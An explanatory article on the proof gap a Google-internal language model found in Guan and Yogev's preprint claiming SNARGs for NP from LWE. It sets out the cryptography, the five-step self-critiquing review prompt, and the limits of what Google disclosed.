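# The error Google's AI found in a 2025 cryptography preprint, and its attribution to Aletheia

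## The event in outline and the cryptography behind it

In late December 2025, two cryptographers, Ziyi Guan of EPFL and Eylon Yogev of Bar-Ilan University, posted a preprint titled "SNARGs for NP from LWE". A SNARG is a very short proof that a computer can check quickly. Guan and Yogev claimed to have built one for a huge class of statements using a single well-studied assumption, which cryptographers had wanted to do for decades. An AI model at Google found a fatal gap in their proof. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) describe in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* how they ran the preprint through an internal Google language model and sent its critique to two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, who confirmed the gap. Guan and Yogev accepted the finding and withdrew the main claim. Sources disagree about which Google system found the gap. Some press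 coverage, such as The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* (2026), credited Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics research agent, whereas Woodruff and colleagues credit only a "Google-internal LLM" and describe the Aletheia papers as independent work.

### NP, SNARGs and soundness

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. For example, solving a giant Sudoku may take longer than anyone can wait, but checking a filled grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes. Cryptographers call the filled grid a witness for the statement "this puzzle has a solution". They often use 3SAT as their example, which is the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". A computer can quickly rewrite any NP statement as a 3SAT formula,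 so a proof system that works for 3SAT works for all of NP. Mohnblatt (2026), in *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, a post for the security firm zkSecurity, describes NP more loosely as computation that real hardware can run. This description is imprecise, but it conveys why engineers care about NP, because "this program, on some input, outputs this result" is an NP statement.

The straightforward way to prove an NP statement is to send the witness, which may be enormous. A SNARG, or succinct non-interactive argument, replaces the witness with one short message. *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems* (Hsieh, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which both the message and the verifier's running time are much smaller than the witness, and the two parties share a common reference string, which is public data that someone has generated honestly beforehand.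 (This Jain is Abhishek Jain, not the Aayush Jain who checked the model's finding.) With a SNARG, a phone could hand a heavy computation to a cloud server and get back the answer with a short proof that it is right. Blockchains already use close relatives of SNARGs to show that thousands of transactions are valid with one small proof.

Such a system needs completeness, which means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. It also needs soundness, which means that no efficient cheating prover can get the verifier to accept a false statement.

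The word "efficient" matters there. Suppose the proofs are 1,000 bits long. If the verifier never accepted a 1,000-bit string as proof of a false statement, then trying every such string would settle whether a statement is true. With short enough proofs, this would solve NP problems far faster than theorists believe possible. So for some false statements, there are almost certainly strings that the verifier would accept. A SNARG is secure because nobody can find one in a feasible amount of time. Cryptographers reserve the word "proof" for systems with statistical soundness, in which even a cheater with unlimited computing power fails, except with tiny probability. Systems that are secure only against cheaters with feasible computing power are called "arguments", and their soundness is computational.

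Soundness can also be adaptive or non-adaptive. A SNARG is adaptively sound if its soundness holds even when the cheater chooses the false statement after seeing the reference string. Non-adaptive soundness only covers statements chosen before the cheater sees the string, so it is weaker and usually easier to prove.

### Reductions, falsifiable assumptions and LWE

Cryptographers argue by reduction because nobody can test a scheme against every possible cheating program. They suppose that a successful cheating program exists, then build a second program that uses it as a subroutine to solve a problem that experts have long failed to solve. If the problem really is hard, the cheating program cannot exist. The same technique connects hard problems to one another. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) recounts Oded Regev's proof that an efficient solver for LWE would yield an efficient algorithm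 for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

If the second program relies on the cheater's output having a property that the scheme does not enforce, the reduction fails and does not guarantee the scheme's security, whether or not anyone knows of an attack. Guan and Yogev's proof failed in this way.

A reduction assumes that some problem is hard, and cryptographers much prefer this assumption to be falsifiable. An assumption is falsifiable if an attacker could show it false by winning a game that an efficient referee can score. "Factoring large numbers is hard" is falsifiable because the referee can publish a number and check the attacker's two factors by multiplying them. Mohnblatt's practical reason for the preference is that when people can test an assumption and nobody has broken it, they have some evidence that it is true.

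Knowledge assumptions fail this test. The best-known one, knowledge of exponent, concerns a program that receives two numbers, g and a secret power of g, and outputs a second pair in the same relation. The assumption is that any program able to do this must "know" the exponent linking g to its output, meaning that another procedure could extract it from the program. To refute this, a critic would have to exhibit a program and show that no extraction procedure works for it, which a referee cannot check by looking at an answer.

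The learning with errors (LWE) assumption is falsifiable. As a small example of the underlying problem, suppose the secret numbers are s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 9, and all arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning that only the remainder after division by 17 is kept. Then 3s₁ + 5s₂ is 57, which leaves a remainder of 6. Adding a small random error, say 1, gives the published equation 3s₁ + 5s₂ ≈ 7. Similarly, 11s₁ + 2s₂ leaves 11, and an error of −1 makes the published value 10. School algebra would quickly recover the secrets if the equations were exact, but each step that combines these equations also combines their errors, and after enough steps the accumulated error hides the answer. An attacker could still solve this example by trying all 289 possible pairs, but trying every possibility is infeasible with hundreds of unknowns and a larger modulus.

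The general statement, as *Beyond LWE* (2026) sets it out, uses a random matrix A with m rows and n columns, a secret vector s and a vector e of small errors:

b = As + e (mod q)

The search version of the problem is to find s, given A and b. The decision version is to distinguish the pair (A, b) from a completely random pair. Guan and Yogev assumed *sub-exponential* hardness, a stronger assumption that even attackers whose running time grows much faster than any polynomial will fail.

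LWE underlies most of lattice-based cryptography, and cryptographers expect it to hold against quantum computers. Recent results have weakened that confidence only for variants that use extra algebraic structure to gain speed. In November 2026, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* described a new quantum algorithm against some versions of two such variants, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. The attack needs far too much computing power to threaten present standards, though it scales much better than earlier ones. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, the family that includes plain LWE, and the group thinks other findings in the same batch strengthen the case for that family.

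### From a checkable proof to a single message

The classical way to build a SNARG starts from a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP. An ordinary witness is hard to verify by spot-checking. For example, a setting of the variables in a 3SAT formula may satisfy all but one of a million clauses, and a verifier who samples a few dozen will almost certainly miss the unsatisfied one. A PCP is a longer, redundant way of writing the proof that spreads any error widely, so that spot checks can find it. The verifier draws a random string, usually written ρ, reads only the few positions that ρ selects, and accepts or rejects. If the statement is false, the verifier rejects with at least some fixed probability, whatever the prover has written. If that probability is one half, the chance that forty independent checks all accept is less than one in a trillion.

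This reduces how much the verifier reads, but not how much the prover sends, since a PCP is longer than the witness it encodes. The verifier also can't ask the prover for only the values at a few positions, because a cheating prover would make up values to suit the questions. The prover has to fix the whole string before it learns which positions the verifier will read.

A vector commitment is a short value that fixes a long string and lets the prover later reveal single positions, each with a short certificate that the revealed value is the original one. The usual construction is a Merkle tree. The prover applies a hash function, which maps long inputs to short outputs, to neighbouring pairs of entries, then to pairs of the results, and so on until a single value, the root, remains. To open one position, the prover reveals the entry and the neighbouring hash value at each level, and the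 verifier recomputes the path to the root. For a string of about a million entries, opening one position requires twenty hash values.

The commitment holds as long as the hash function is collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. This guarantee is only computational, because the root is far shorter than the string and a vast number of strings therefore share any given root. A cheater with realistic computing power cannot find two of them.

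Joe Kilian put the two parts together in 1992, in a protocol of four messages:

1. The verifier chooses a collision-resistant hash function and sends its description.
2. The prover writes out the PCP, hashes it into a tree and sends the root.
3. The verifier draws ρ at random and sends it.
4. The prover sends the values at the positions ρ picks out, with their openings. The verifier checks the openings against the root and runs the PCP test on the values.

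The security argument is a reduction. Suppose a cheater often convinces this verifier of a false statement. The reduction runs the cheater until it sends its root, then replays it from that point many times with fresh choices of ρ and collects the answers. If the answers never conflict, they form a single string that fools the PCP verifier more often than the PCP's soundness allows. If they do conflict, the cheater has opened one position in two ways, and the two paths to the root contain a collision in the hash function. Kilian needed no other assumption. *A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* (2026) notes in its review of the classical case that any collision-resistant hash function will do.

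The protocol is succinct but interactive, and a blockchain, for instance, cannot hold a conversation with everyone who will ever check a transaction. Silvio Micali removed the conversation in 1994 with a device that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had invented for signatures. In the Fiat–Shamir transformation the prover computes the verifier's random question itself, by applying a second hash function to the message it has just produced:

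ρ = H(root)

The prover then answers its own question and sends the root, the answers and the openings in one message. The verifier recomputes H(root), so the prover cannot choose a convenient ρ. The common reference string can include the descriptions of both hash functions.

Micali proved this secure in the random oracle model, where H is a random function that everyone, including cheaters, can use only by querying it. Each new root therefore produces a fresh, unpredictable question. A cheater can still try many roots and hope for an easy question, but if a false PCP survives a random question with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the chance that any of 2⁶⁰ attempts succeeds is at most about 2⁻⁴⁰.

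A real hash function is a fixed public program, and a cheater can study its code. Anyone who applies the random-oracle security result to the real scheme is therefore assuming, without proof, that it still holds. Theorists have built contrived schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every concrete hash function.

Cryptographers have largely solved the problem for protocols with statistical soundness, as Guan and Yogev's *SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model*, a later version of the disputed preprint, explains. In these protocols, once a false statement and a first message are fixed, a cheater could answer only a tiny set of the possible questions. Designers can therefore build a hash function whose outputs no cheater with feasible computing power can make fall in that set. They call such functions correlation-intractable and can construct them from LWE.

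Kilian's protocol does not allow this, because its first message is only a root. Many strings share that root, so almost any question may be answerable from one of them, and there is no small fixed set of bad questions for the hash function to avoid. James Bartusek and co-authors even constructed a collision-resistant hash function for the tree that makes Micali's scheme unsound *whatever* function is used as H. Making the scheme work without a random oracle therefore requires a commitment with some special structure. Guan and Yogev proposed one that statistically fixes a short digest of the PCP, which they called a shadow. The gap was in their construction of shadows.

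### Why cryptographers wanted a SNARG from LWE alone

SNARGs for all of NP already existed in 2025, and blockchains used them. Woodruff and colleagues group them into three approaches and criticize each.

The most efficient constructions rely on idealized models, chiefly the random oracle model. Another such model is the generic group model, in which attackers may use an algebraic group only through its basic operations. Systems of this kind work well in practice. The objection to them is that their security proofs assume an ideal hash function or group, which deployed systems do not have.

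The second route relies on knowledge assumptions. It avoids the random oracle and gives very short proofs, as in Mohnblatt's example, the widely used system Groth16. But the assumption is not falsifiable, so going unbroken for years is weaker evidence for it than for the hardness of factoring or LWE. Woodruff and colleagues add that some knowledge assumptions have consequences "too strong to be true".

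Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, is the remaining route and the only one of the three that rests on falsifiable assumptions. An obfuscator rewrites a program to hide its inner workings while keeping its outputs the same. More precisely, if two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell from the obfuscated version which one was obfuscated. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, while the other, padded to the same length, computes n(n+1)/2. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) calls obfuscation the most powerful primitive that cryptographers have conceived and describes some twenty years of work on it, with many failed attempts.

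Amit Sahai and Brent Waters showed in 2014 how to build a SNARG from indistinguishability obfuscation. The reference string contains an obfuscated program with a secret key inside. The program takes a statement and a witness and, if the witness is valid, outputs a short code computed from the key and the statement. That code is the proof, and its length does not depend on the witness. A second obfuscated program checks the code.

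*Praxis* (2026), a paper on the related tool of witness encryption, notes that iO now exists under well-founded assumptions, which answers the old complaint that nobody knew whether it existed at all. Guan and Yogev still call iO a heavy assumption, as much for the complexity of its constructions as for the computation they require, and Mohnblatt even calls it "impossible-to-implement". iO also seems stronger than the task should need. Kilian built interactive succinct arguments from a collision-resistant hash function, and it would be strange if removing the interaction required the strongest object in the field.

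A SNARG from LWE alone would have avoided all three objections, because its proof would apply to real hash functions, rest on a falsifiable assumption and need no obfuscation. There was reason to hope for one, since researchers had already used LWE and similar assumptions to build SNARGs for ordinary deterministic computations and for large batches of NP statements. In *SNARGs Under LWE via Propositional Proofs*, Zhengzhong Jin (who later confirmed the gap), Kalai and colleagues extended this work to NP problems for which every false statement has a short refutation in a standard logical system. Most theorists doubt that such refutations exist for all of NP, and a SNARG for all of NP from LWE was still missing. In June 2026, Hsieh and colleagues still called the existence of SNARGs from standard assumptions such as LWE the "most pressing question" in the area.

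Another known obstacle was a theorem that Gentry and Wichs proved in *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions* (2010). It shows that, if NP contains sufficiently hard problems, no black-box reduction can establish adaptive soundness for a SNARG for NP from any falsifiable assumption. A black-box reduction treats the cheater as a sealed device, feeding it inputs and reading its outputs. The theorem does not rule out reductions that look inside the cheater, and Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues use one in *SNARGs for NP and Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited* (2026), with the help of an unproved mathematical conjecture. The theorem also does not cover non-adaptive soundness, which is all that Guan and Yogev claim in the later versions of their paper. Chen and Jin have since proved similar barriers to non-adaptive soundness in *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with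 Short CRS* (2026), but only for SNARGs whose reference string is much shorter than the witness.

### Where the preprint appeared

Guan and Yogev posted their paper on the Cryptology ePrint Archive, the field's main preprint server. The archive grew out of the Theory of Cryptology Library, which the archive's own history traces to Oded Goldreich in 1996. Authors upload their own papers and can replace them with revised versions. The editors check that a submission falls within cryptology and meets minimal acceptance criteria and publishing conditions, but they do not referee it, so a paper can appear there without anyone besides its authors having checked the proofs.

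The archive received this paper on 26 December 2025. It still lists the paper as a preprint, now under a new title, as Guan and Yogev (2025), *Micali’s SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*. Mohnblatt recalls that cryptographers celebrated the result when it came out, and that a few days later Guan announced on X that the paper had a bug neither author knew how to fix.

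## What the preprint claimed and where its proof failed

The first version of the preprint claimed that if LWE is sub-exponentially hard, then every problem in NP has a SNARG. According to Woodruff and colleagues, LWE was the only assumption.

The construction followed Micali's outline, combining a PCP, a commitment and a hash function that supplies the verifier's random question ρ. Its PCP and commitment were new. The PCP had a "shadow", and the lattice-based commitment, called a function vector commitment, was designed to bind the prover to that shadow. Together they were meant to give a correlation-intractable hash function a small, fixed set of bad questions to avoid, which Kilian's protocol lacks. If the commitment fixed a digest that already determines the verifier's verdicts, it would also fix the set of bad questions, which would be small for a false statement.

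### PCP shadows

A shadow is a short digest of a PCP string Π that predicts, for any ρ, whether the verifier will accept. In a later version of the paper, Guan and Yogev describe it with two algorithms. The first, F, computes the shadow z from the statement x, the string Π and some random bits γ. The second, the decider D, takes x, z and ρ and outputs 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject":

z = F(x, Π; γ)

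D(x, z, ρ) = 0 or 1

The verifier uses the randomness ρ to choose which positions to read, while the randomness γ only affects how F computes the shadow.

The later version contains a simple shadow that needs no γ. Suppose the verifier has 1,000,000 possible values of ρ, divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. A new verifier picks a block at random and accepts only if the old verifier would accept for every value in the block. F computes the new verifier's verdict on each block and stores the verdicts as a list of 1,000 bits. D then looks up the bit for the chosen block. The new verifier has to read up to 1,000 times as many positions as the old one, but the digest is far shorter than the proof.

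A shadow has to satisfy three conditions whenever the statement x is false. The first is correctness, which means that the decider's prediction matches the verifier's verdict. Writing V(Π, ρ) for the verdict of a verifier who reads Π, the condition is that for every Π and every ρ,

Pr over γ [ V(Π, ρ) ≠ D(x, z, ρ) ] ≤ ε_c

for some small error ε_c. The decider may therefore be wrong for a few values of γ. In the block example it is never wrong.

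Sparsity means that no shadow makes the decider accept too many values of ρ. For every possible shadow z,

Pr over ρ [ D(x, z, ρ) = 1 ] ≤ ε_s

In the block example, suppose the old verifier accepts a false statement for at most half of its random values. Those 500,000 values can completely fill at most 500 blocks, so the decider accepts at most half of the blocks, whatever the prover wrote in Π.

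Consistency ties the shadow to the positions that the verifier reads. Let Q be those positions for a given ρ, and let Π[Q] be the values there. A verifier using ρ cannot distinguish Π from another string Π′ if Π[Q] = Π′[Q]. As Woodruff and colleagues report it, the original definition required two such proofs to have the same shadow for every γ:

F(x, Π; γ) = F(x, Π′; γ)

The later version requires only that the decider reach the same decision on both shadows.

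The prover cannot just send the shadow, even though it is short and determines the verdicts. If theorists are right that 3SAT takes exponential time, a digest with far fewer bits than the number of variables cannot serve as a witness for it. Otherwise a computer could solve 3SAT faster by trying every possible digest. Guan and Yogev explain that a shadow is not a witness because nobody can check that a given z came from an actual proof string. In the block example, a cheater could write down 1,000 accepting verdicts for a false statement, even though no string Π has that list as its shadow. So the prover still has to commit to a whole string, and the commitment has to fix that string's shadow.

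### Function vector commitments

A short commitment cannot statistically bind the prover to a long string, but it can statistically bind the prover to something short that depends on the string. Existing hash functions already did this for a single position. Whoever generates the public parameters picks a secret position i. The hash value then fixes the entry at position i, even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power, and a secret key called the trapdoor recovers that entry from the hash value. The parameters do not reveal i, so the prover does not know which entry it cannot change.

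A function vector commitment replaces the secret position with a secret function f. The setup produces public parameters and a trapdoor td. Given a commitment cm, the holder of the trapdoor can compute

y = Extract(td, cm)

If the prover committed honestly to a string m, then the extracted digest y equals f(m). Guan and Yogev require two security properties. *Function statistical binding* means that if a prover opens the positions Q with values a and the verifier accepts, then, except with negligible probability, some string m exists with m[Q] = a and f(m) = y. The prover may have had no particular string in mind. *Function hiding* means that no efficient adversary can tell from the public parameters which of two functions they contain.

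When f is the shadow function F(x, ·; γ), the extracted value y is a shadow. The later version achieves this with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The public parameters contain an encrypted description of f. The prover evaluates f on its string under the encryption and uses the result, an encrypted shadow that it cannot read, as the commitment. To show that it did this honestly, the prover attaches a proof from an existing SNARG based on indistinguishability obfuscation, a tool that the original preprint claimed to avoid.

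Hiding the function matters because it keeps the prover from learning γ. Correctness allows the decider to be wrong for a few values of γ, so a prover who knew γ could look for a string on which the decider is wrong at that value. Guan and Yogev note that such a prover could easily fool the decider every time.

### How the soundness argument uses both

Guan and Yogev start with a simpler case, in which the verifier privately holds the trapdoor. The verifier extracts the shadow z from the commitment, draws a fresh ρ, and accepts if the prover's opening is valid and D(x, z, ρ) = 1. The prover fixes z before the verifier draws ρ, so sparsity limits how often a false statement can pass.

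In a public scheme, nobody may hold a trapdoor. The verifier runs the same checks as in Micali's scheme. The parameters do not even contain the shadow function, only a dummy function that outputs zeros. The shadow function and the trapdoor appear only in the security proof, which runs as follows in the later version:

1. Suppose a cheater can often make the verifier accept some false statement x. The reduction replaces the dummy function with F(x, ·; γ) for a random γ. By function hiding, the cheater must succeed almost as often as before, since any noticeable change would give a way to tell the two functions apart.
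2. The reduction extracts a shadow z from the cheater's commitment cm. By function statistical binding, some string Π has this shadow and agrees with the values that the cheater opened.
3. If D(x, z, ρ) = 1, the cheater has found a commitment whose hash value is a bad question. Sparsity guarantees that bad questions are rare for every commitment, so the cheater has defeated the correlation-intractable hash function.
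4. If D(x, z, ρ) = 0, the verifier accepted although the decider predicted a rejection. By correctness, this happens for only a few values of γ, so a cheater who often achieves it must have learned something about a γ that the parameters should hide.

The reduction needs x before it generates the parameters, because x is part of the function it puts in them. The argument therefore gives only non-adaptive soundness.

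The third step contains the "small set of bad questions" that Kilian's protocol lacked. In symbols, the bad pairs are

R = { (cm, ρ) : D(x, Extract(td, cm), ρ) = 1 }

Once the trapdoor is fixed, each commitment has exactly one extracted shadow, and sparsity bounds the number of bad ρ for that shadow. Known hash functions from LWE cannot avoid every sparse relation, but they can avoid those with a suitable product structure. Repeating the PCP test t times gives R that structure. If a single test accepts at most half of the possible questions, t tests together accept at most a fraction 2⁻ᵗ.

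The fourth step needs consistency. To turn the cheater into an algorithm that guesses γ, the reduction has to find the values of γ for which the decider would be wrong. It can't compute the shadows of Π because it has only the positions that the cheater opened. Guan and Yogev therefore build a substitute string Π′, with the opened values at the positions in Q and one arbitrary symbol everywhere else. The algorithm computes the shadow of Π′ for every possible γ and lists the values for which the decider wrongly rejects.

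The proof can substitute Π′ for Π because consistency ensures that they agree wherever the verifier reads. If the decider is wrong about Π at the hidden γ, it must also be wrong about Π′ there, so γ is on the list. The list is short by correctness, so a random choice from it finds γ more often than blind guessing would, which contradicts function hiding. This argument requires consistency to hold at the particular γ that the parameters contain.

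### Perfect and statistical consistency

The original preprint defined consistency in property 3 of its Definition 4.1 and built its PCP in Section 4.3. The two did not match. The account of the mismatch in Woodruff and colleagues carries particular weight because Woodruff wrote that section together with the preprint's own authors, Guan and Yogev. Definition 4.1 demanded perfect consistency, so two valid proofs that agree at the positions read had to have identical shadows for every choice of γ. The construction achieved only statistical consistency. The two shadows matched with high probability over the choice of γ, but there could be exceptional values for which they differed. For two such proofs Π and Π′, the requirements are:

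| | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Perfect consistency (Definition 4.1) | F(x, Π; γ) = F(x, Π′; γ) for every γ |
| Statistical consistency (Section 4.3) | Pr over γ [ F(x, Π; γ) ≠ F(x, Π′; γ) ] is very small |

For example, suppose γ has 20 bits, and so 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible values. Take two proofs that agree at the positions read, and suppose their shadows differ for exactly 10 of those values. Random draws of γ will produce a mismatch about once in 105,000 times, so the shadows match with a probability above 99.999%. But the statement "the shadows match for every value of γ" is false, as it would be with even one exception. Using more random bits can make mismatches rarer without eliminating them. With 128 bits and an error probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, there would still be 2⁶⁸ values that cause a mismatch, although a random draw would practically never hit one.

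It also matters whether someone chooses the proofs before or after γ. Another pair of proofs may have 10 different bad values, so with about 105,000 pairs, each of the 1,048,576 possible values of γ could be bad for some pair, even though each pair fails only once in 105,000 draws. A guarantee for two proofs fixed in advance is therefore weaker than one for proofs that a cheater chooses after seeing parameters that depend on γ.

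These numbers illustrate the definitions. They are not an attack and do not describe the preprint's construction. Woodruff and colleagues do not say how many bad values that construction allowed.

Statistical guarantees are common in cryptography, and the correctness of a shadow is itself only statistical. The weaker form of consistency was a problem here because, as Woodruff and colleagues explain, the soundness proof relied heavily on the perfect form. The proof assumed that once the prover had opened a commitment, the shadow underneath was unique and well-defined. Perfect consistency justifies this assumption because it guarantees that two strings that agree at the opened positions have the same shadow. If consistency is only statistical, their shadows can differ when γ takes a bad value, so the proof does not cover every case.

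The reduction was supposed to convert any successful cheater into an algorithm that breaks LWE, but without perfect consistency it does not do this for every cheater. Woodruff and colleagues describe this failure without giving an example of a bad value of γ or saying whether a different argument could tolerate such values.

### A gap, an attack and a refutation

The mismatch shows that the proof has a gap, but not that the theorem is false or that anyone can break the scheme.

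To break the scheme, an attacker would have to get the verifier to accept a proof of a false statement. Anyone could check such a proof by running the verifier on it. A general attack could also be an efficient algorithm with a proof that it succeeds. Woodruff and colleagues write that the flaw "would allow an adversary to forge a valid argument for a false statement", but they give neither a forged argument nor an algorithm for producing one. They suggest that an adversary could look for bad values of the randomness. At least in the later version of the scheme, however, the parameters hide γ from the prover, and Woodruff and colleagues do not explain how an adversary would get around this.

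No other account of the case reports an attack either, or anything like the hash function that Bartusek and co-authors used to make Micali's scheme unsound. Mohnblatt writes of a bug that the authors could not fix. Guan and Yogev's current abstract describes no break of the original scheme. They argue there that no single attack can defeat Micali's construction for every choice of its components, but this result concerns the general framework and does not show that the original lattice-based version was secure. Woodruff and colleagues' sentence about forgery is therefore best read as meaning that the proof no longer rules out forgery.

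A scheme can lack a full soundness proof for years without anyone breaking it. The proof for the LWE-based SNARG of Jin and colleagues, for example, covers only problems whose false statements have short refutations in the logical system Extended Frege. In 2026, Hsieh and colleagues proved that a variant of the scheme is sound for all of NP if some standard assumptions and a new hypothesis about unprovability hold. They also point out that an attack would be surprising. Anyone who proved from standard assumptions that such a scheme is secure in its original, limited setting but insecure for all of NP would also have shown that some true formulas have no short Extended Frege proofs. In 2015, Alexander Razborov posed the problem of deriving such a result from computational assumptions, and it is still open. The Guan–Yogev scheme is a different construction, so this work does not show that it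 is secure, but it does show that a missing proof is little evidence that an attack exists.

Refuting the theorem would be harder still. In its basic form, the theorem is that if LWE is sub-exponentially hard, then SNARGs for NP exist. Even a successful attack on the preprint's scheme would not refute this, because some other scheme might work. A refutation would have to show both that LWE is sub-exponentially hard and that no SNARG for NP exists. Showing that LWE is hard would by itself prove that P differs from NP. The Gentry–Wichs barrier does not refute the theorem, because it does not cover non-adaptive soundness.

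Cryptographers have good reason to think that SNARGs for NP exist. Sahai and Waters's construction gives them if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, and the hardness of LWE implies that one-way functions do. The preprint claimed to construct SNARGs for NP from LWE alone, but its proof did not establish this. Woodruff and colleagues write that without perfect consistency "the main theorem does not hold". Their evidence is the failed reduction, which shows only that the theorem is unproven.

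## How Google's model reviewed the preprint, and whether it was Aletheia

The only detailed first-hand account of how the model found the gap is a short section in the roughly 150-page collection of case studies by Woodruff and colleagues. They ran the preprint through the model to test how well AI systems can do research in theoretical computer science. They do not explain why they picked this preprint.

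### The five-step review

According to Woodruff and colleagues, a model that is simply told to "check the proof" often returns a superficial review, or one with hallucinations, which are confident statements with no basis in the paper. They therefore wrote a longer prompt that cast the model as a meticulous and adversarial reviewer and told it to work in five steps:

1. Write a strictly objective first review that only identifies errors and suggests improvements.
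2. Criticize that review: verify every derivation, look for hallucinations, and make sure that each claimed error is substantive.
3. Write a revised review that includes the corrections.
4. Criticize the review a second time, refining its logic and checking that it covers the whole paper, including the appendices.
5. Write a final review that meets strict mathematical standards.

In the first round of criticism, the model mainly looks for claims to delete, such as an "error" that disappears when it works through the derivation again. In the second, it also looks for problems that the earlier reviews missed. This matters for a gap like this one, because finding it required comparing a definition with a construction elsewhere in the paper.

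Woodruff and colleagues report that nobody gave the model hints about where to look or intervened between the steps. Most of their other case studies were long conversations in which a researcher steered the model, and they list the adversarial review as one of a few that went beyond ordinary chat. People still chose the paper, wrote the prompt and decided what to do with the result.

The same model wrote the reviews and criticized them, which may not be the best arrangement. Mohnblatt describes a similar loop in his firm zkSecurity's code-auditing tool, where one wave of AI agents reviews a codebase and a second wave reviews the findings. The firm noticed that the second pass works better when a different agent or a different model does it. Mohnblatt gives no figures and says nobody yet knows why this happens or whether the effect is real.

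### The rule about complete and partial proofs

The prompt ended with a block of instructions that Woodruff and colleagues summarize but print only as "(rigor text)". According to their summary, the model could use the label "Complete Proof" only if it had verified every step, and had to use "Structured Partial Progress" if there was even one gap. It also had to mark each gap or unproven assumption with a specific tag.

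Under the rule, a reviewer of the preprint could not have called the soundness argument complete, however convincing the rest of it looked, because the argument needs perfect consistency and the construction provides only statistical consistency. The reviewer would also have had to tag the place where the argument uses perfect consistency. This is a reconstruction from the summary, since Google has not published the tagged text.

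The rigor text was probably not written for reviewing, since the line that introduces it begins "For your proof", which fits a task where the model has to prove something itself. In another case study, on a conjecture about online algorithms, Woodruff's co-authors say they add a prompt about mathematical rigor throughout the paper but do not give its details. If that prompt is the same text, the model reviewed the preprint using a standard meant for its own proofs.

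### The noise in the final review

The final review identified the mismatch and explained why it mattered for the soundness proof. It also included less relevant issues, which Woodruff and colleagues call "noise". Some of these had therefore remained after two rounds of self-criticism meant to leave only substantive errors.

Mohnblatt points out that the account does not make clear whether the noise included false positives (reported errors that aren't errors) or only correct but minor remarks. An author can deal with a correct remark about notation in a minute, but may need a day to show that a reported fatal flaw isn't real.

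It is also unclear how much sorting the human readers had to do. Woodruff and colleagues write that the model presented the gap as more than a technicality, but they do not report whether it presented any of the irrelevant issues as equally serious. If it did, the experts who read the critique had to pick the gap out of a list as well as confirm it.

### What Google did not publish

Nobody outside Google can repeat the experiment because, as Mohnblatt notes, neither the specific model nor the rigor text is public. A researcher could give the five steps to a public Gemini model, but the result would reveal little about the original system.

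Google has not published any of the reviews either. Without the first one, readers can't tell whether the model noticed the gap immediately or only after criticizing itself. Woodruff and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models can find deep technical flaws "with the right prompting strategy", specifically one that enforces self-correction and verification. The model did find the gap with this prompt, but they don't report giving it the same preprint with a plain request to check it, so their evidence doesn't show that the prompt was necessary.

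Woodruff and colleagues also do not say how many times they ran the model, and since they mention no repeated runs, there may have been only one. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so one run may find a gap that the next misses. If only one run in ten found this gap, a user would need to read about ten reviews, each with its own noise, for a good chance of seeing it.

The most important omission is how many other papers the model reviewed. It may have reviewed only this preprint, or a hundred papers that yielded one result worth writing about.

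In the same month, Google disclosed much more about Aletheia, its mathematics research agent. For *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) put their prompts and the model's outputs online. They also propose that when AI was essential to a mathematical result, researchers should publish at least the most important raw prompts and outputs, those containing the essential new insights. The cryptography case falls short of this standard because readers have only a description of its most important output, the final review.

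### What a single success can show

Even with these omissions, the case shows that a language model found a real and fatal gap in a research-level cryptography proof at least once. Anyone can check the gap independently by comparing the definition with the construction in the first version of the preprint. The model is also unlikely to have repeated a correction from memory, because the paper was only days old when the model reviewed it, and its authors had not yet announced any bug.

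The case cannot show how often the method works. Suppose a reviewing system catches the fatal flaw in only 5% of flawed papers. If its developers try it on 50 such papers, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

so they will very probably have a success to report. A system that catches 95% of flaws could produce the same report after a single paper. Someone who reads only about the success cannot tell these systems apart, although one would be nearly useless as a safeguard and the other would be excellent. The same problem applies to false alarms, since the report does not reveal how many sound papers the system would have condemned.

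Woodruff and colleagues openly describe their paper as a collection of cases in which researchers worked successfully with Google's models. Google built the model, chose the case and benefits from the publicity, so the absence of failures is uninformative. Feng and colleagues write that people tend to report only successes in public, and give this as their reason for running Aletheia on hundreds of open problems and counting its failures too.

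Guan and Yogev helped write the case study. This supports the claim that the gap is real, because they had strong reason to contest a finding that left them without their main theorem. Their involvement does not supply the missing numbers, because it concerns only one paper.

### Which model Google used

Woodruff and colleagues call the reviewer only a "Google-internal LLM" in the case study. In their abstract, they write that they used Gemini-based models, "in particular Gemini Deep Think and its advanced variants", for the collection as a whole. In *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, Luong and Mirrokni (2026), who led the overall project, also attribute the collaborations in Woodruff and colleagues' paper to an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. The reviewer was therefore most likely an unreleased variant of Deep Think, though none of these authors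 ties a particular version to this case.

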